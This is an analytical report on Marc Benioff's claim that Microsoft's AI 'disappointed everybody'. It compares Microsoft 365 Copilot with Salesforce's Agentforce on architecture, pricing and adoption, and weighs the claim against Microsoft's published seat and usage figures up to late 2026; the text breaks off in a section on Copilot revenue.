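# Marc Benioff's claim that Microsoft's AI has disappointed everybody

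## Salesforce, Microsoft and the products in dispute

Marc Benioff, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast published on 10 January 2025 that Microsoft had disappointed everybody with its approach to artificial intelligence. Salesforce competes with Microsoft and had just begun to sell its own AI product, Agentforce. It was pitching Agentforce against Microsoft 365 Copilot (Copilot for short), the paid AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams.

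### Where the two companies compete

Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to record their customers, sales and support cases. Benioff started the company in 1999 after 13 years at the database firm Oracle. He says in Stratechery's *An Interview with Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff about AI Abundance* that he had concluded the internet would change both how companies received software and how they paid for it. Salesforce's customers would use its programs over the internet and pay a subscription, an arrangement now known as software as a service (SaaS). Microsoft sells its Office programs in much the same way today, as Microsoft 365.

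In the Masters of Scale interview *Marc Benioff*, from autumn 2024, Benioff put Salesforce's revenue for the year at $38 billion. By his own ranking, the company was first in CRM and second to Microsoft in business software as a whole.

Salesforce and Microsoft compete in several markets. Microsoft sells a CRM product, Dynamics 365, and Salesforce has owned Slack, a workplace messaging service that competes with Microsoft Teams, since 2021. AI has increased the overlap. According to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, Microsoft has included its AI tools for sales, service and finance staff in the ordinary Copilot licence at no extra cost since October 2025. A company that buys Copilot for its office workers therefore already has AI tools for salespeople and support staff, the people Salesforce builds for.

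Copilot went on sale in November 2023, according to *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft's Copilot AI tool as the next 'Clippy'* (Rogelberg, 2024). Salesforce announced Agentforce in September 2024, when a few dozen companies were piloting it, and Benioff told Masters of Scale that every customer would get access on 25 October. By the time of the podcast, Copilot had been on the market for fourteen months and Agentforce for about eleven weeks, so only Copilot had been out long enough to disappoint customers. Rogelberg also pointed out that Benioff's criticisms of Copilot served Salesforce's interests. That doesn't make them wrong, but the evidence for them has to come from someone else.

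### Assistants, agents and the many Copilots

Salesforce's pitch rests on a distinction between assistants and agents. An assistant answers or drafts something when a person asks, while an agent uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with limited supervision. Salesforce Ben, a site that covers Salesforce products, contrasts agents with the company's earlier AI, which could recommend what to do next but left a person to do it. Benioff's favourite example in late 2024 was a hospital whose agent books a scan, arranges the blood tests and calls the patient afterwards. His interviewer at Stratechery remarked that the organisation initiates this kind of work, whereas an employee has to prompt Copilot.

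That was a reasonable description of the main products in 2024, though Microsoft was already adding agent features. It no longer distinguishes the companies, because Microsoft now advertises agents that submit expense reports, open help-desk tickets and update CRM systems, and Salesforce sells AI to help employees as well as customers.

The name "Copilot" causes more trouble, because Microsoft has put it on a whole family of products:

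- GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. It has its own subscriptions and plays no part in Word or Outlook.
- The consumer Copilot is a free chatbot for the general public.
- Copilot Chat is a chatbot for the workplace that comes with eligible Microsoft 365 plans at no extra cost. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, it draws on the public web and cannot call up a company's files, emails or chats by itself. The user has to paste the text in, upload the file or go through an agent that has access.

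Only Microsoft 365 Copilot costs $30 a month and searches the employee's work. The products became harder to tell apart in September 2026, when Microsoft presented a single app that merges the consumer Copilot app with the Microsoft 365 one (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). Someone who says "we have Copilot at work" may well mean the free chatbot, so a survey that doesn't ask which product they have will mix people who have the full product with people who have never seen it.

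### How Copilot answers a request

Suppose an employee remembers that a colleague once praised a vendor's design work and wants to find the email. The example comes from Microsoft, whose documentation describes roughly this sequence:

1. The employee types the request into Copilot, in Outlook or another app.
2. Copilot searches the company's data. Part of this is ordinary keyword matching. The other part uses what Microsoft calls a semantic index, which stores each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for praise can then turn up an email whose author was "elated" or "amazed" and never used the word. The search returns only material that this employee already has permission to open.
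3. Copilot adds what it found to the employee's request and sends the whole package to a language model, the trained system that produces the text. OpenAI supplied the models at first, and Microsoft now offers Anthropic's too.
4. The model writes a draft. Copilot checks it against the company's data again and, as Microsoft explains, runs safety, security and privacy reviews. If the request calls for a change in the app, it also generates the command for that.
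5. The result appears in the app, where the employee can keep it, edit it or throw it away.

The second and third steps are together known as grounding, which means giving the model relevant documents or records to base its answer on. A language model has no information about last Tuesday's meeting, for example, unless someone gives it the notes. Grounding is most of what a business pays for in Copilot compared with a general chatbot.

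Microsoft warns that Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source, and an outdated one when it works from an old version of a file. The company advises users to check the cited sources before they act. Some material, such as shared mailboxes and archived mail, is not in the semantic index.

Copilot follows a company's access rules exactly as they stand, including careless ones. An employee who always had access to a salary spreadsheet but didn't know where it was may now find it by asking Copilot an innocent question about pay. The industry calls this oversharing. Microsoft tells administrators how to exclude sites with payroll or personnel data from the search, but someone at the company has to know those sites exist and exclude them.

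Microsoft now sells most of this grounding technology as Work IQ, which draws on more than email and documents. Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026) lists business processes in Dynamics 365 among Work IQ's sources, which brings Copilot into Salesforce's market. Under the same announcement, companies without a Microsoft 365 subscription can buy Copilot from 1 December 2026. Those buyers get the models and a set of plugins for Google's office software, but not Work IQ.

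### How an Agentforce agent answers a customer

Agentforce is a platform, so the customer company has to set up an agent from three kinds of building block before the agent can do anything. Subagents are the areas of work that the agent may handle, such as orders or returns. Instructions are the rules for each area, in ordinary language. Actions are tools for tasks such as looking up a record, changing an address or sending an email. The Atlas Reasoning Engine, as Salesforce calls it, sits above these. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* describes it as a combination of prompts, code and calls to a language model.

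When a shopper asks on a store's website where her order is, the engine matches her question to the subagent for orders and follows that subagent's instructions. The agent asks for her email address and runs an action that checks it against the customer records. Another action fetches her latest order from the store's order system. The language model then writes a reply with the status and expected delivery date. The engine chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so the conversation can take a different course if, for example, the email address matches no customer.

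An agent can take only the actions on its list, so one without a refund tool can't issue a refund. Instructions are a weaker limit because they shape the prompt given to the language model, which can misinterpret it. Benioff conceded to Stratechery that no company's model, including Salesforce's, was 100% accurate yet, so people had to stay in the process.

If the shopper asks for a human, the agent transfers her immediately by default. Salesforce acknowledges that the transfer skips the subagent's instructions, so the agent cannot collect an order number or try a fix first. A company that wants more control can write its own if-then rules for when and how to escalate. The employee who takes over works in the same support console and, according to Salesforce, sees everything the shopper has already told the agent.

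Despite the dispute between their makers, the two products are built similarly. Each retrieves a company's data, passes it to a language model and acts on the output. Benioff compared the language model to the sugar in a cake, one ingredient among several, and said that Salesforce's advantage was the 230 petabytes of customer data it already held. Microsoft could make a similar case about email and documents.

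A bigger practical difference is who sees the output first. An employee reads Copilot's draft before anyone else does, so a bad one mostly wastes that employee's time, while a bad answer from a customer-facing Agentforce agent goes straight to the customer. Agentforce's benefits in customer support are also easier to measure, because the company's software logs whether the agent settled each case or passed it to a person. Copilot saves a few minutes at a time over a working day, and nobody records them.

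### What each one costs

On 18 July 2023, Microsoft announced that Copilot would cost $30 per user per month on top of an existing Microsoft 365 subscription (Directions on Microsoft, 2023). Customers initially had to buy at least 300 licences, but Microsoft dropped that minimum in January 2024. The price has not changed since, and Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* still listed it as $30 at the start of December 2026. A day later, Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) noted that Microsoft had closed the old add-on to new orders and replaced it with a standalone licence, which also costs $30 according to Muchiri's *Microsoft bietet Copilot jetzt separat an*.

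Agentforce began at $2 per conversation. In May 2025, Salesforce added a charge of $0.10 per action, which customers pay in "Flex Credits" (Salesforce, 2025). Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* now also lists several per-employee licences.

| Product | List price in 2026 | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | $30 per user per month | Seats |
| Copilot Business (up to 300 users) | $21 per user per month, on offer from $18 | Seats |
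| Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes Copilot | $99 per user per month | Seats |
| Copilot Cowork, Code and Autopilot, for longer tasks that a user hands off | Copilot Credits | Use |
| Agentforce for customers' questions | $2 per conversation or $0.10 per action | Use |
| Agentforce for all employees | $5 per user per month, plus credits | Seats and use |
| Agentforce add-ons for sales, service and industry staff | $125 or $150 per user per month | Seats |
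| Agentforce 1 Editions | From $550 per user per month | Seats, with 2.5 million credits a year per organisation |

Charging by the action instead of by the conversation can change a bill a great deal. The shopper's question about her order takes two actions, or $0.20. A store with 20 such questions a day would pay $120 a month by the action and $1,200 by the conversation. The two methods cost the same only when a conversation takes 20 actions. Salesforce justified the newer method by arguing that the price should depend on the job, comparing a lawyer at $300 an hour with a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn for $30.

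### Why seats and use give different evidence

A seat is one paid licence for one employee, whether or not that employee ever opens the product. A company with 1,000 Copilot seats at list price pays Microsoft $360,000 a year, even if only 100 employees use Copilot, in which case each actual user costs $3,600. The number of seats sold is therefore good evidence of what buyers expected, but judging whether they got it requires other figures, such as renewals or counts of active users (people who used the product within some period, by a definition that the vendor picks). Bundles make seat counts even harder to interpret, because a company may buy the E7 package for its security features and get Copilot seats with it.

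Charges for use come closer than charges per seat to showing that the product is doing something. The same $360,000 would buy 3.6 million Agentforce actions, and a pay-as-you-go customer whose agents sit idle pays nothing. But customers are also charged for actions that don't help them. An agent that looks up the wrong order has still performed a billable lookup, and one that takes six steps where two would do earns Salesforce three times as much. Credits can also be paid for and never used, as seats can, because customers can commit to them in advance and Salesforce does not carry unused ones over into the next subscription term.

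By late 2026 each company had adopted part of the other's pricing method. Salesforce sells seats with unmetered use for employees. Microsoft has moved to a subscription that covers everyday work, with longer tasks drawing on credits that it bills separately. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) calls this a license-plus-consumption strategy. Microsoft made consumption billing the default for small-business customers on 2 November 2026. When Benioff spoke in January 2025, though, Copilot was chiefly sold by the seat, so it could have high sales and still disappoint many users.

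## What Benioff said, when, and in answer to what

Benioff made the remark to Logan Bartlett, a venture capitalist at Redpoint who invests in software companies, on Bartlett's podcast about the industry. The episode, *EP 127* (2025) of The Logan Bartlett Show, came out on 10 January and runs for 41 minutes. The show's page lists Benioff's response to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, from 11:48 to 14:16. Some readers will have seen the remark dated June 2026, but no such statement from that month has been found.

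It is less certain that he used the word "everybody". Digitpatrox's *A huge disaster*, which has the longest quotations from the passage, gives "disappointed everybody" only as a paraphrase. ITdaily's *Salesforce CEO* puts "disappointed everyone" in quotation marks and bases its headline on the phrase. But ITdaily is a weak source for his exact words, because it has him saying that customers hardly use Copilot unless they already have a ChatGPT licence. In the other accounts he said the reverse, that customers barely use Copilot and do so only when they have no ChatGPT licence.

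So "everybody" may be a reporter's summary. The rest of the passage is better supported, because Tech.co's *Salesforce CEO Calls Microsoft's AI 'a Huge Disaster'* (2025) and Hughes's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff slams Microsoft Copilot as "a disaster"* carry much the same quotations. But Hughes credits the trade site IT Pro, so these accounts may not be independent.

### Nadella's prediction

In December 2024, the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner asked Nadella on their podcast, BG2, whether Microsoft's Copilot-first approach would make some of its existing software obsolete. He answered with a forecast about business applications in general, which *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024) describes in some detail.

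Nadella began by describing business applications, which he said "are essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do to a stored record. Business logic means the rules about who may do those things and when.

A salesperson might want to offer a customer 25% off at a company where a manager has to approve anything above 20%. Today that rule is built into the CRM program. The salesperson fills in a form, the program sends it to the manager, and after approval the program updates the record. The finance department and the warehouse each have another program with its own rules.

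Nadella expects the rules to move out of these programs and into AI agents that work across all of them. The salesperson would tell an agent what she wants, and it would apply the discount rule, check the stock, get the manager's approval and record the result in each database. All the logic would then be in what Nadella called the AI tier, and the CRM program would do little except store records. A company can switch to a cheaper store of records without its staff noticing much. That is why he thought people would then replace the back ends, and said that the notion of business applications would probably "collapse" in the agent era.

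He applied this to Microsoft's own products. He said Microsoft was itself aggressively trying to collapse the back ends in Dynamics, the line that competes with Salesforce, because customers were asking for business applications built around AI. His other example was Excel, where Copilot can now plan an analysis, run it in the programming language Python and use the spreadsheet as a scratchpad. Fisher noticed that this example differs from the forecast, since Excel survives and becomes more capable.

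Ivan Landabaso, a partner at the investment firm JME Ventures, found the idea compelling but expected the move to be slow and complicated, with older systems lasting for years because companies depend on them so heavily. Reliability is another problem, because a language model can misread an instruction, whereas a conventional program applies the 20% rule the same way every time. A company could get around this by writing its rules as ordinary code in the new AI tier, but it would then be rebuilding much of the application it meant to get rid of.

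According to an analysis at Cloud Wars, a site about the business software industry, Nadella's main aim in making the forecast was to present Microsoft as the company best placed to lead the change. The analysis also predicted that the publicity would help Salesforce more than Microsoft over the following months, partly because Benioff promoted agents so tirelessly. As Hughes pointed out, Nadella did not mention Salesforce, but Salesforce is the largest seller of the kind of software he was describing.

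### Benioff's reply

When the forecast was put to him on Bartlett's show, Benioff said Microsoft had disappointed everybody with its approach to AI and had largely repackaged OpenAI's technology. In Tech.co's version, he said it had dropped OpenAI into Excel. He said customers were not finding themselves transformed and called Copilot a "huge disaster" for Microsoft's branding. He added that customers were right not to take Microsoft seriously in AI because it did not even make the AI itself, though he acknowledged that it was a very good company. Salesforce, he said, already had thousands of customers in production and was delivering trillions of AI transactions.

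According to Tech.co, Benioff had already spoken of "a couple of trillion" transactions a week in October 2024. Agentforce had only pilot customers then, so if there really were that many transactions, nearly all of them must have come from Salesforce's older AI features.

Very little of this answers Nadella's forecast that business applications will collapse. That could happen even if Copilot is a bad product, since the agents that take over their functions might come from OpenAI, Anthropic or a company that doesn't exist yet. Only Benioff's claim about production bears on the forecast. An AI tier has to work before it can take over a company's rules, and Benioff was arguing that Salesforce had built one that worked and Microsoft had not.

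He gave a better answer in December 2024, when he told Brady (2024), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff bashes Microsoft*, that AI has to be grounded in a company's data, metadata (descriptions of what the data means and how it fits together) and workflows, and that Copilot was not. That is too strong, because Copilot does ground its answers in emails and documents. The criticism is fairer if he meant customer records and the processes around them.

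The point has some force as an answer to Nadella. If the records and rules are the scarce part, a company like Salesforce can add agents to them more easily than an agent maker can acquire them. On a later results call, which Cloud Wars covered, Benioff dismissed talk of the death of SaaS as nonsense and quoted the Gospel of Matthew on wheat and chaff. He still rejected the idea in August 2026, when *Marc Benioff Maintains "There is No SaaSpocalypse"* (Willing, 2026) reported his argument that language models were becoming a commodity and that this would make business applications more important.

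What divides the two men, I.e. Microsoft's forecast from Salesforce's defence, is whether the rules can leave the application.

Records are fairly easy to export. If an agent can also follow the rules from outside Salesforce, the company is left selling storage. But if the rules are too closely tied to the data to move, any agent has to work through Salesforce, which can charge for that.

The commodity argument is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that Microsoft buys in its models, which should matter little if models are interchangeable. Salesforce does the same. In February 2026, Benioff advertised its Slackbot assistant as built on Anthropic's Claude.

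### How the charge developed

Benioff had been criticizing Copilot since at least the end of August 2024. On a results call that month, he said customers were not getting the accuracy they wanted from it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says Microsoft Copilot has disappointed many customers*). Microsoft replied that it was hearing something quite different from its customers.

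In September, Benioff compared Microsoft's AI to Clippy, the animated paper clip that used to offer unwanted help to people writing in Word. Rogelberg covered the comparison at the time of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. It has lasted longer than any other part of Benioff's campaign.

The October attacks were the broadest. In his Masters of Scale interview, released on the podcast Rapid Response, Benioff accused Microsoft of a "tremendous disservice" to the industry and to AI research. In the passage, which Beebom quotes at length, he said that Copilot didn't work, that it spewed data all over the floors, and that he had not found one customer who had done transformational work with it. He also predicted that Copilot would not be around and that Agentforce would become the leading supplier of agents. Microsoft still sells Copilot, so the first prediction has failed.

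Benioff also cited outside evidence in October. In a post on 17 October, he cited the research firm Gartner as saying that Copilot was spilling data everywhere. He had already used another Gartner finding in the interview, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) relayed from Business Insider in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff blasts rival Microsoft's 'disappointing' Copilot*. Of 132 IT leaders surveyed, only 6%, or about eight people, had finished a pilot of Copilot and were moving to wide-scale adoption. This shows that companies were slow to commit, but a company still testing Copilot after less than a year was not necessarily disappointed by it.

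In another post that month, Benioff called Copilot a flop and Microsoft's turn to agents a panic. He said this was because Microsoft lacked the data, metadata and security models for "real corporate intelligence". TweakTown's *Salesforce CEO says 'Copilot is a flop'* shows that he immediately went on, in the same post, to promote Agentforce as "what AI was meant to be".

After the podcast, Benioff sharpened his complaint about OpenAI by calling Microsoft "an OpenAI reseller", according to Windows Central's *Salesforce CEO claims Microsoft repackaged ChatGPT as Copilot*. Windows Central linked the label to Salesforce's annual results in February 2025. A year later he again called Copilot "Clippy 2.0" in a post about Slackbot, which Fisher (2026) analysed in *Benioff Calls Copilot "Clippy 2.0"… Again, Says Slackbot Solves Customer Context Gaps*. At Dreamforce in September 2026 he again called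 Copilot "the new Clippy", according to Insider Monkey's *The New Clippy*.

The argument with Nadella had moved little by that last occasion. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) described Salesforce as trying to dispel fears that AI would make its products obsolete and that chatbots would become the main place where people get work done. Salesforce's new product, AIforce, connects a company's data and workflows to AI tools. Benioff called it an "interface revolution". He was conceding that the screens people use would change a great deal, but insisting that the data underneath would stay with Salesforce.

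### From "so many" to "everybody"

The table compares whom Benioff described as disappointed with what Salesforce had to sell or report at the time.

| Date | Who was disappointed | Salesforce's business at the time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "so many customers" | Quarterly results, with the Agentforce launch a month away | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Late October 2024 | "so many of our customers" | General release of Agentforce that week | Fortune (2024) |
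| December 2024 | "many of our customers" | Launch of Agentforce 2.0 | Brady |
| 10 January 2025 | "everybody" (paraphrase) | Agentforce 2.0, about three weeks old | Digitpatrox |
| Early 2025 | "our customers" | Annual results on 26 February | Windows Central |
| February 2026 | Nobody specified ("Clippy 2.0") | New Slackbot, on general release since January | Fisher |
| September 2026 | Nobody specified ("the new Clippy") | Launch of AIforce | Insider Monkey |

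"Everybody" is the exception here. Benioff had spoken of many customers before the podcast, and he went back to "our customers" soon afterwards. The word was therefore more likely a flourish, his or a reporter's, than a sign that he had learned something new over Christmas.

Every entry coincides with a launch or a set of results, partly because chief executives give most of their interviews when they have something to announce. Over two years, Benioff recommended first Agentforce, then Slackbot, then AIforce instead of Copilot. He repeated the same insult throughout, although Microsoft changed Copilot considerably in that time. Salesforce also posted the Logan Bartlett Show episode on its news site, so the company evidently regarded the interview as good publicity.

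Benioff has a grievance against Microsoft as well as a sales target. Fisher recalls an interview in which Benioff spoke of the "horrible things" Microsoft did to Slack before Salesforce bought it. Benioff was referring to Microsoft's bundling of Teams with Office, which the European Commission investigated.

### Five charges that evidence can test

The podcast remark and the statements around it contain five separate claims:

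1. Customers barely use Copilot. Usage records can test this, ideally by showing how many people with a seat open the product in a given week. Benioff's aside about ChatGPT is a harsher claim, that people who have both tools choose ChatGPT, and only figures from workplaces with both can settle it.
2. Copilot does not change how customers work. Trials can measure time saved or work produced. They can't say where "transformational" begins, and Benioff never set a threshold. Someone who saves ten minutes a day on email has gained something without being transformed.
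3. Copilot is inaccurate and exposes data. Accuracy calls for checking its answers against correct ones. The complaint about data is vaguer, because "spews data" might mean leaks to outsiders or it might mean oversharing within the company, which fits better with how Copilot works.
4. Microsoft only repackages OpenAI. Contracts and product documents can show whose models Copilot runs on. OpenAI did supply them at first, so the dispute is over the word "only" and how much Microsoft's own search and grounding add.
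5. Salesforce does better. This requires the same tests for Agentforce. Benioff invited the comparison himself when he said, around the February 2025 results, that few other vendors could show agents running at scale.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. People may use a product every day and get little from it, and a product built on someone else's model may be excellent. Evidence that Microsoft relies on OpenAI therefore doesn't show that customers are unhappy.

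### What "everybody" could reasonably mean

Benioff presumably didn't mean literally that Microsoft has disappointed everybody. One satisfied customer would make that claim false.

"So many customers" has the opposite problem, because it is almost impossible to refute. If Copilot had 10,000 business customers and 70% of them were happy, Benioff could still meet 3,000 unhappy ones and honestly report what they told him. His sample was also skewed, because he was hearing from Salesforce's customers, who knew they were talking to the head of a rival firm and had some reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

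A claim worth testing lies between these two, namely that the typical Copilot customer got clearly less than Microsoft had led it to expect. It concerns the typical customer so that a few delighted or furious companies don't decide the matter, and it refers to expectations because disappointment depends on what a buyer was promised. Microsoft had promised a lot. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Nadella had compared the significance of Copilot's launch with that of the PC and the internet, and Benioff told Business Insider that Microsoft had disappointed customers through the "level of hype" around its AI. Copilot could therefore save people enough time to justify $30 a month and still be a disappointment.

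Some people inside Microsoft seem to have seen such a gap between promise and product. Tech.co cites a November 2024 Business Insider report in which an anonymous employee said the support wasn't there for AI to do 75% of what Microsoft claimed. The complaint is relevant, but one unnamed employee is thin evidence about customers.

Results from 2023 and 2024 bear on whether Benioff was right when he spoke to Bartlett. Copilot has since gained agents and a choice of models, so he needs newer evidence to support still calling it Clippy in September 2026.

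## Microsoft's figures on Copilot customers, seats and revenue

In August 2024, the same week Benioff told investors that Copilot had disappointed customers, Microsoft responded with growth figures in a statement to the trade magazine CRN. CRN's *Salesforce’s Benioff Says Microsoft AI ‘Has Disappointed So Many Customers’* quotes Jared Spataro, a Microsoft vice president responsible for AI at work, as saying that the number of Copilot customers had grown by over 60% in the last quarter and that daily users had more than doubled. Spataro called this "a clear indicator of Copilot's value in the market".

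In October, after Benioff's "tremendous disservice" remark, Microsoft told Fortune that nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies used Copilot. Berger (2024), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff claims Microsoft has done a ‘tremendous disservice’*, also repeated the 60% growth in customers, which was probably the same quarter's figure, since Microsoft did not hold its next results call until 30 October 2024. Berger, however, reported that daily users had "nearly" doubled.

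The Fortune 500 figure is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many seats each company bought. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 is just under 300 companies, which would have bought about 15,000 seats in total at 50 each, or about 6 million at 20,000 each. Now that the 300-seat minimum is gone, even a company with a handful of seats could count as a user.

Spataro's figures are a little better. If the number of customers grew by 60% while daily users doubled, the average customer had about a quarter more daily users than three months earlier (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25). Companies may have been buying more seats, or employees may have been opening Copilot more often. Neither would be likely if most customers were giving up on it. But Spataro gave no starting number and did not address Benioff's complaint about accuracy.

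### The figures since 2024

In October 2025, according to CIO Dive, Nadella said that Microsoft's Copilot products had 150 million monthly active users. That total covers the whole family, so it is of very little use for judging the paid product. The number of paid Copilot seats is much more useful. Microsoft put it at 15 million on its results call of 28 January 2026, over 20 million in April and over 30 million in July. It gave no new total in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

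The table sets out the main disclosures. Apart from the one for October 2025, they concern Copilot itself.

| Date | Paid seats | Growth and use | Large customers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Not given | Not given | Customers with over 10,000 seats more than doubled in a quarter | CRN |
| August 2024 | Not given | Customers up over 60% and daily users more than doubled in a quarter | Not given | CRN |
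| October 2024 | Not given | Daily users nearly doubled in a quarter | Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 | Berger |
| October 2025 | Not given | 150 million monthly users of all Copilot products | Not given | CIO Dive |
| January 2026 | 15 million | Seats added up over 160% on a year earlier; daily users up tenfold; conversations per user doubled | Customers with over 35,000 seats tripled in a year | Microsoft |
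| April 2026 | Over 20 million | Seats added up 250% on a year earlier; queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter | Customers with over 50,000 seats quadrupled in a year | Microsoft |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | Seats added more than double the previous quarter's; conversations per user nearly doubled in a year | Customers with over 50,000 seats up more than sevenfold in a year | Microsoft |
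| October 2026 | Not given | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year | Customers with over 50,000 seats up more than eightfold in a year | Millward |

Microsoft chooses what to disclose each quarter, and it has changed its measures over time. Its threshold for a "large" customer was 10,000 seats in 2024, 35,000 in January 2026 and 50,000 from April. Raising the threshold is natural as a product grows, but it means readers can't follow one series from Benioff's first attack to the present.

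In April 2026, Microsoft said that it had added 250% more Copilot seats than in the same quarter of the previous year. The total had just risen by about 5 million, from 15 million to a little over 20 million. An increase of 250% means three and a half times as many, so Microsoft must have added only about 1.4 million seats in the first three months of 2025, the quarter in which Benioff spoke to Bartlett. The growth is impressive, but it started from a low base. Marketing also helped somewhat, as Microsoft listed higher advertising spending on Copilot among its costs for the April results.

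### How many of the seats are in use

The table does not include the share of seats used each week, which would be the best test of Benioff's charge that customers barely use Copilot. But one can estimate an upper limit on daily users at the time of the podcast.

In January 2026, Microsoft said that Copilot's daily users had risen tenfold in a year. If it counted only people with a paid seat, Copilot had at most 15 million daily users at the end of 2025, and therefore at most about 1.5 million at the end of 2024, days before Benioff's remark. Either Copilot still had very few seats then, or many people with seats didn't use it on a typical day. Only the second would support Benioff. The calculation fails if Microsoft also counted people who use the free Copilot Chat, of whom it said there were "multiples more" than paid seats.

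For 2026 Microsoft has offered several signs of heavy use:

- In April it said that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the level of Outlook, and in July that it was on par with both Outlook and Teams. It didn't define engagement. This can hardly mean that as many people use Copilot as use Outlook, so it presumably refers to how often those who do use it come back.
- In July it said that customers now reach "high usage" within days of deployment, where they used to take months. Here it did give a definition, which is that over 80% of a customer's users are active in a month. Someone who tries Copilot once in that month probably counts as active, and Microsoft didn't say how many customers get that far.
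- In October it said that the number of automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, which suggests that people were handing over whole jobs as well as asking questions.

The October figure for daily users, a rise of nearly 50%, may include some consumers. Microsoft had just combined chat and its agent features in one Copilot for both businesses and consumers. In 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October call, Nadella gives the figure immediately after describing this merged product.

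Nadella said in July 2026 that user satisfaction scores for Copilot had doubled over the previous three quarters, and Microsoft reported a further rise of nearly 20% on its October call. He meant this as good news, and it is. But it is also awkward for Microsoft, because it means that in autumn 2025, about nine months after the podcast, the score was only half what it would be the following summer. Microsoft didn't disclose the scale, so outsiders can't tell whether users went from unhappy to content or from content to delighted.

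A renewal rate would be better evidence than these figures, because companies decide whether to renew after using Copilot and paying for it. The nearest substitute is evidence that customers are buying more seats. Between April and July 2026, the number of large companies that had deployed Copilot to most of their office staff grew by nearly 75%. Some of them may have bought all those seats at once, but a company that expands after a pilot was probably satisfied with it.

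### Seats that come in a bundle

The rise from 20 million to 30 million seats coincided with the launch of the E7 bundle, which combines Copilot with Microsoft's E5 subscription, its Entra security products and Agent 365, a tool for managing AI agents. According to Microsoft, hundreds of large customers had bought millions of E7 seats two months after the launch. By October, thousands of customers had bought the bundle.

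Microsoft didn't say how many of the new Copilot seats came from the E7 bundle. If 3 million out of 10 million did, for example, almost a third of the increase came from companies that may have cared more about the rest of the bundle. Those companies still chose an expensive package that included Copilot, so they presumably thought Copilot was worth something.

### What share of possible buyers has bought

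A company needed a Microsoft 365 subscription to buy Copilot until this month, so the number of commercial Microsoft 365 seats gives a rough count of the employees who could have had it. There were over 450 million of those seats in January 2026:

15 million ÷ 450 million = 3.3%

That is about one employee in thirty. For the most recent estimate, Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, puts the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October. The latest total for Copilot is from July:

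30 million ÷ 470 million = 6.4%

This is about one in sixteen. The true share in October was probably higher, because Copilot seats had been growing much faster than subscriptions.

The calculation makes Copilot look less popular than it is among the people it was designed for. The 470 million seats include those of frontline workers such as shop assistants and nurses, who may spend little of their day in Word or Excel. Microsoft says most of its recent growth in subscriptions has come from frontline workers and small businesses. If 170 million of the seats (an invented number) belonged to people with no real use for Copilot, the share among the rest would be 10%.

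It would also be wrong to count everyone else as disappointed, because many of their employers have never tried Copilot, and some may find that the free Copilot Chat does enough. The low share does show that, almost three years after the launch, most employers had not decided that Copilot was worth $30 a month for most of their staff. Nadella had likened the launch to the PC and the internet, and by that standard 3.3% in January 2026 was a slow start. The number of seats then doubled in six months, which would be unlikely if Copilot had disappointed everybody.

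### Accenture's 740,000 seats

Microsoft's largest announced Copilot customer is the consulting firm Accenture. Microsoft said in April 2026 that Accenture had over 740,000 seats and called it the largest Copilot win to date. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would cost:

740,000 × $30 × 12 = $266.4 million a year

So Accenture pays at most about $266 million a year for them. It probably pays a good deal less, because a customer of that size can negotiate a discount. At 30% off, the bill would be about $186 million. Accenture may also have bought Copilot as part of a larger agreement with Microsoft, in which case the price of a seat depends partly on how the total is divided among the products. If the contract phases in payments as employees receive access, Accenture would pay less in the early years. Only charges for use, which Microsoft introduced for Copilot Cowork in July,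 could raise the total.

Accenture is a counterexample to Benioff's claim, because a company doesn't buy Copilot seats for practically its whole staff if its pilot went badly. But Accenture is an unusual customer. It earns money by helping other companies install software like this, and it can sell Copilot more convincingly if its own people use it. According to overfeed.news' *Microsoft and Salesforce Launch Copilotforce, Tie Customer Data into Microsoft AI* (2026), Accenture is the design and implementation partner for the product that Microsoft and Salesforce announced together in November. It is also a major Salesforce customer, with 55,000 users.

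The same is true of many of the other large customers Microsoft has named. In July, Nadella listed NHS England (505,000 staff), EY (400,000, through E7), KPMG (over 276,000), HSBC (200,000) and ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Together with Accenture, they account for about 2.7 million seats, or 9% of the total, assuming all of those seats were already paid for. NHS England and KPMG were still rolling Copilot out. About 1.6 million of the seats belong to Accenture, EY, KPMG and three Indian IT services companies, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro. All six advise clients on technology or install it for them.

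Since then, customers from other industries have joined the list. Nadella said in October that Volkswagen planned to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees, but this was only a plan, announced the week before. "Copilot" is mistranslated as a driver-assistance system in 东方财富网's version of his remarks.

The other 91% of seats matter more for deciding what the typical customer thinks, and Microsoft has published much less about them.

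### How much money Copilot brings in

Microsoft did not give a dollar figure for Copilot revenue on the July call. Nadella said that "Copilot revenue accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter", but he was talking about GitHub Copilot, the tool for programmers.

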